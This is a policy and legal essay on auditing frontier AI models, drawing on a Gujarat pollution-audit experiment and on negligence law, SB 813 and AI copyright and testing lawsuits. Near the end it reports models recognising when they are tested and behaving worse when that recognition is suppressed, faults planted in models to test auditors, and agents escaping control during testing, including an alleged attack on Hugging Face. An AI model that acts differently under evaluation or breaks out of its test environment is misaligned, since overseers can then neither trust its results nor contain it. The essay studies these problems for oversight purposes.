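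The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
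4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of those plants, without telling the plants' auditors that they might.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Many of these were just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

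The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Plants had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment.

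Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. For example, an auditor who faces checks but depends on the plant for work can still gain from a reputation for leniency.

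### From factories to frontier models

The failure of Gujarat's old rules may be the most useful lesson for AI. Auditors were certified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their certificates, yet almost a third of the readings falsely showed compliance. California's credential for auditors and the FRONTIER Act rely heavily on similar tools and let the developer choose its auditor. Central payment of auditors would be easy to copy, because collecting money from a handful of AI developers is simpler than collecting it from hundreds of factories.

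Random assignment is harder. AI has perhaps a few dozen evaluators, comparable to Gujarat's 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, but AI evaluators specialise. The Gujarat firms could all take the same samples, whereas a lottery among AI evaluators might send biologists to inspect a company's network security. A lottery within each speciality would avoid this but might have only two or three entrants. With so few developers, each evaluator would also audit the same ones repeatedly, and might want research access or a job from a company it had just audited.

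The back-checks worked because a chimney's emissions have a value that two teams can measure with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator could put the same 500 questions to a stored copy of a model and compare the scores. It couldn't check a week of red-teaming this way, because two honest and skilled teams may find different faults.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person in charge randomly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could test AI evaluators this way by having a fault planted in a copy of a model, as Marks and colleagues planted a hidden aim. Evaluators who kept missing planted faults could lose pay or their licence. The developer would probably have to help prepare the copy, and would then need to keep the fault secret from the evaluators.

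The two industries also have different problems. Gujarat's auditors could get the readings they needed, but many invented them. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators make up results, and METR has openly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. The known problems in AI are narrow assignments, short deadlines and redactions, none of which a lottery would fix. Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished offenders, so more accurate AI audits might change much less in a country where no authority acts on them.

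### Leaks and closer dependence

Developers can reply that deeper access makes leaks more likely, and that auditors who work for several companies could carry secrets between them.

Casper and colleagues answer that the weights can stay on the developer's servers if auditors work through a special interface or in a secure room at the developer's offices. Auditors using the interface could first try their tests on a mock version of the model. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

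The safeguards are incomplete. Casper and colleagues warn that some results of a model's internal calculations could let an outsider reconstruct its weights, so a developer needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone else needs to decide whether to uphold the objection. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

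Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That is plausible, but the risk from auditors comes on top of the risk from employees, so a developer can fairly ask that each extra form of access have a purpose.

Deep access may also make evaluators less independent, because people who work in a developer's offices can come to share its outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also found that better incentives can make auditors more truthful, but the auditors they studied spent only about three days a year at each plant. METR's staff at Anthropic have far more contact with the company.

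An evaluator whose methods require internal access also has more to lose if a developer withdraws it. Someone with an ordinary account can keep testing the released product unless the developer bans her. It would therefore be unwise to let embedded evaluators replace outside testers. If the embedded team reported that a model's safeguards worked but outsiders kept getting past them, the disagreement would show what to investigate next.

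### Measuring how much is enough

Researchers could measure the value of access by repeating the hidden-aim experiment on a larger scale. They might plant ten different faults in several models and recruit 40 teams of similar skill. They would randomly assign each team one of four kinds of access and either one week or four, then count the faults found and the false alarms. If teams that could only switch off the filters found nearly as many faults as teams with the weights, a law could omit a requirement to share the weights. If teams given four weeks found twice as many faults as teams given one, legislators would have a good argument for a minimum of 20 business days.

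Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so researchers should also study past incidents to see what access would have revealed the problem beforehand. For example, inspecting the test environment might have exposed the flaw that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face, but prompting a released chatbot would not have.

To check evaluators' independence, a regulator could copy the back-checks used in Gujarat. It would choose and pay a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the assessments, with the same model version, access and time as the first. If evaluators chosen by developers consistently reported fewer or milder faults than the second evaluators, that would suggest bias. The Gujarat audits produced thousands of readings from hundreds of plants, but frontier developers release only a few major models a year. The regulator would therefore have to compare many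 separate tests of each model to get a clear answer within a few years.

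## What a test result proves in law

A court or regulator must decide what an evaluator's report proves, even when the evaluator is honest and had deep access. A red-team finding can be strong evidence that a model is dangerous and that its developer knew it. A clean result can help a developer show that it took care, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Testing and negligence

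Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of injury claim that clearly applies to American AI developers today. An injured person generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable harm.

Suppose a red team finds that a chatbot sometimes tells people with diabetes to stop taking insulin. The developer releases it anyway, and a user who follows the advice is hospitalized. The developer can't plausibly call the harm unforeseeable, because its own testers saw the fault. If a cheap filter would have stopped the advice, releasing the chatbot without one looks careless. But if the developer had instead used the finding to make such answers extremely rare before release, the red team's report would be evidence that it took care.

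Causation is harder to prove if the developer's mistake was testing too little. The user would have to show that more testing would have prevented her injury, and nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks this will defeat many claims. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. A developer that never tested its model's medical advice could lose under that reasoning.

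Plaintiffs and developers already argue about testing in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that "GPT-4o passed that testing". In the cases Ramakrishnan examined, each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

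He also proposes letting a plaintiff take her case to a jury just by showing that a model malfunctioned badly, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. Under that rule, the developer could not use a clean test result to end the case early, but could still use it to persuade the jury.

### How voluntary standards acquire legal force

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. It relies on *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. A working radio would have brought a weather warning. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

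By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse weak testing by pointing out that its competitors test no better. A court looking for a higher standard might use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST. Kierans and colleagues add that a developer strengthens the case against itself if it publicly commits to such a standard and then ignores it.

Ramakrishnan agrees that standards matter even if no regulator enforces them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as "strongly probative of negligence". Ramakrishnan's 2026 article adds that a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practice on testing will give them some protection. But compliance isn't a complete defence. According to the 2024 article, courts typically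 treat even compliance with binding regulations as necessary but not sufficient.

Kierans and colleagues go further than their tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*, supports. They conclude that if a company has not prepared the plan NIST suggests for halting work on a system that poses unacceptable risk, it would be liable for any resulting damage. But NIST leaves users free to apply its framework as they see fit, and the court held only that following common practice is no excuse, not that voluntary guidance creates a duty. A plaintiff would also have to show that a plan would have prevented her injury. A jury could treat the lack of a plan as evidence of carelessness, or decide that it made no difference.

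### SB 813's rule on audits

Under California's SB 813, an audit that followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from the audited AI system, according to the final text on GovBuddy. A jury can count the audit in the developer's favour and still find the developer negligent. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

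According to the law firm's summary on Mondaq, the rule's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The rule covers the fact that an audit took place, not its outcome, and doesn't specify which side that fact helps. A developer that commissioned an audit and ignored its warnings would probably do worse in front of a jury than one whose auditor found no problems. The rule may change little, because California courts could already consider an audit as evidence of care.

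Earlier versions offered developers much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill and the amendment that weakened it, which the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) confirms was in the next version. Suppose a certified or audited model injures someone, and internal emails show that its developer had noticed the fault:

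| Version | Legal effect | Likely result for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | It wins unless the plaintiff proves intent |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took care, unless contrary evidence appears | The emails could defeat the presumption |
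| Final law, September 2026 | An audit is one piece of evidence | The jury weighs the audit against the emails |

The evidence rule seems to have been added late. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which summarises the June 2026 version, mentions neither a presumption nor a rule on evidence.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the original defence would give companies a reason not to look for dangers in a certified model, so that nobody could show they had meant to cause harm. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already tell a court it had met a good standard, and that victims should not lose their claims if the standard was bad.

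The best argument for stronger protection from liability is that companies have little reason to volunteer for an audit that doesn't clearly benefit them. Kierans and colleagues recommend capping the liability of certified developers, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for American nuclear operators. But that Act also ensures that insurance money is available to victims, whereas the original SB 813 would have left many people harmed by AI with nothing.

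Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider penalties instead. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not used competent and credibly independent evaluators. This would encourage outside testing without taking away anyone's claim. The threat of extra damages would influence a developer less where a catastrophe would bankrupt it anyway.

### When testing proves knowledge

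A company that tests its product creates a record of what it knew. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous. Without those tests, Ford might still have been negligent, but the plaintiffs would have found it harder to prove that Ford had consciously ignored the danger.

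Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers have the same reason to avoid learning too much about their models' dangers. A bad test result can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused her injury, and if the developer released the model anyway, the result can expose the developer to punitive damages. He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because American regulators can require the makers of those products to test them and report dangers. The EU's AI Act requires testing of the most capable models, so this part of his argument applies mainly to the United States.

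A company also takes a legal risk by not testing, because negligence covers dangers it should have known about. If every other developer tests whether its models help with biological weapons, a developer that doesn't will look careless. The incentive not to test is therefore strongest for dangers that nobody else tests for yet, where new evidence would be most valuable. Ramakrishnan reasons from incentives and experience with other dangerous products, and doesn't measure how much testing AI developers avoid. Developers do publish some unflattering results, so fear of lawsuits doesn't stop all testing.

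### Tests run by lawyers

A developer can also have its lawyers direct the tests and try to keep the results secret. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a developer might withhold its lawyer's memo about the insulin advice, but an engineer who saw the advice could still have to testify about it.

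The best-known ruling on prompts is in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors. Their lawyers had prompted ChatGPT to summarise the authors' books and attached some of the answers to the complaint. OpenAI asked for all the prompts, including those that had produced nothing useful. A magistrate judge granted the request in June 2024, but District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed most of that order in August. She held that the prompts were opinion work product, which gets the strongest protection, because they reflected the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT. The authors had to hand over only the prompts and account settings behind the answers used in the complaint.

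The case later moved to a federal court in New York, which is handling it together with other copyright suits against OpenAI. Those suits were still pending in November 2026. The ruling on prompts doesn't bind other courts.

A developer that tests its own model before release can't easily rely on *Tremblay*, because the authors' lawyers in that case wrote their prompts in order to sue. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had supervised the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer would likewise need the safety tests it runs before every launch for business reasons, even if no one threatened to sue. A one-off test that lawyers design after a user threatens to sue has a much better chance of protection.

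A developer generally can't tell a jury that its tests prove it was careful and then withhold related tests that went badly. It may have to give up using the good results to keep the bad ones secret.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that after a data breach, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the client's security staff, or had them write no report at all. This secrecy made the client less likely to learn how to prevent the next breach. The paper recommends protecting the confidentiality of such investigations whether or not a lawyer is involved, so that companies don't need to route them through lawyers.

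AI developers could make the same mistake. If a lawyer keeps the insulin finding in a confidential memo, the engineers who could fix the problem may never see it. Schwarcz and colleagues studied responses to breaches, not tests before release, so their interviews show how this can happen but not whether AI developers do it.

### The prompts behind the New York Times suit

In its 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* showed that ChatGPT could reproduce long passages of its articles. OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT and alleged that this had taken tens of thousands of attempts. A lawyer for the *Times* answered that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let most of the newspaper's copyright claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations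 are true, so he did not decide whether the *Times* had manipulated ChatGPT. The suit is part of the same pending litigation as *Tremblay*.

The number of attempts a tester made matters for some questions but not for others. If the model reproduces a long article word for word once, that is good evidence that it memorised the article. But if the *Times* wants to show that ordinary readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for a subscription, a success that took thousands of tries proves very little. Under the *Tremblay* ruling, a plaintiff's lawyers may be able to withhold their failed attempts, which would make it hard for the court to tell how often the model produces the output at issue.

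### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose testers ask the chatbot 1,000 questions about insulin and it never gives the dangerous advice. If it fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often set the upper bound on *p* at the value that would give a clean run this long only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

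| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

After 1,000 clean trials, the chatbot may never fail, but the test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 failures. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. It might be if the failure is getting a restaurant's opening hours wrong, but not if it is telling patients to stop taking insulin. A court told that a model "passed" should therefore ask how many trials it passed and what failure rate the developer was willing to accept.

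The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the test. Attackers break this assumption because they search for inputs that make the model fail. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then reuse the successful prompt or post it online, and it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it.

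Testers' attempts are rarely independent. A red-teamer learns much less from 200 versions of the same trick than from 200 unrelated attempts. But skilled attackers ask harder questions than most customers do, so 1,000 failed attempts by experts may be stronger evidence of safety in ordinary use than the rule of three suggests.

### The sceptics and the tests that models recognise

Sorelle Friedler and colleagues argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), a report for the research institute Data & Society, that red-teaming works best on clearly defined faults. It can show, for example, that a chatbot reveals credit card numbers, but not whether a hospital should use the chatbot or how the chatbot affects patients over a year. They want developers to combine red-teaming with other methods, such as impact assessments and outside audits.

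In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed published exercises and research. They found little agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it, or what developers should report and do afterwards. They conclude that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre. Courts could then give developers credit for red-teaming without checking whether it works, as Edelman found they had done with employers' grievance procedures.

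A newer problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave leading models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations. The best models told the two apart far better than chance, though not as well as people did. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind won't correct the result. The rule of three would give an ever smaller bound on the failure rate in tests, while the rate in real use could be much higher.

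Defenders of evaluations can reply that without tests, a court or regulator would have to rely on the developer's word or wait for people to get hurt. Kierans and colleagues cite Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart for the warning that tests may not set an upper limit on risk, but Barnett and Thiergart also accept that tests can show what a model is at least able to do. That is enough to justify delaying a launch when a model helps a tester with a nerve agent. Doctors also rely on drug trials that are too small to reveal rare side effects, and keep monitoring patients after a drug is approved.

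A regulator can learn more from a clean result than a jury can, because it can set conditions before the test. It can require developers to report the number of attempts, the failures and any discarded runs, and to disguise tests as ordinary use. It can also act on a finding before anyone is injured, whereas a negligence claim normally has to wait for harm.

### California's suit over incidents in testing

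On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over harm that arose during testing. The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. It seeks financial penalties and court-ordered changes to how OpenAI works, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026).

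The attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state uses these incidents to argue that OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that it couldn't contain them, and to challenge the company's assurances that it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

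OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It had also called the attack a "warning shot". Its openness may have given the state some of its evidence, as Ramakrishnan's argument would predict. But saying less might not have protected OpenAI, since the state also accuses it of stonewalling the investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

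What the 80 incidents prove may depend largely on when OpenAI learned of them. If its staff knew about many of them before July, the incidents are strong evidence that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. If OpenAI found most of them only when it searched its records afterwards, they are better evidence that its monitoring was poor.
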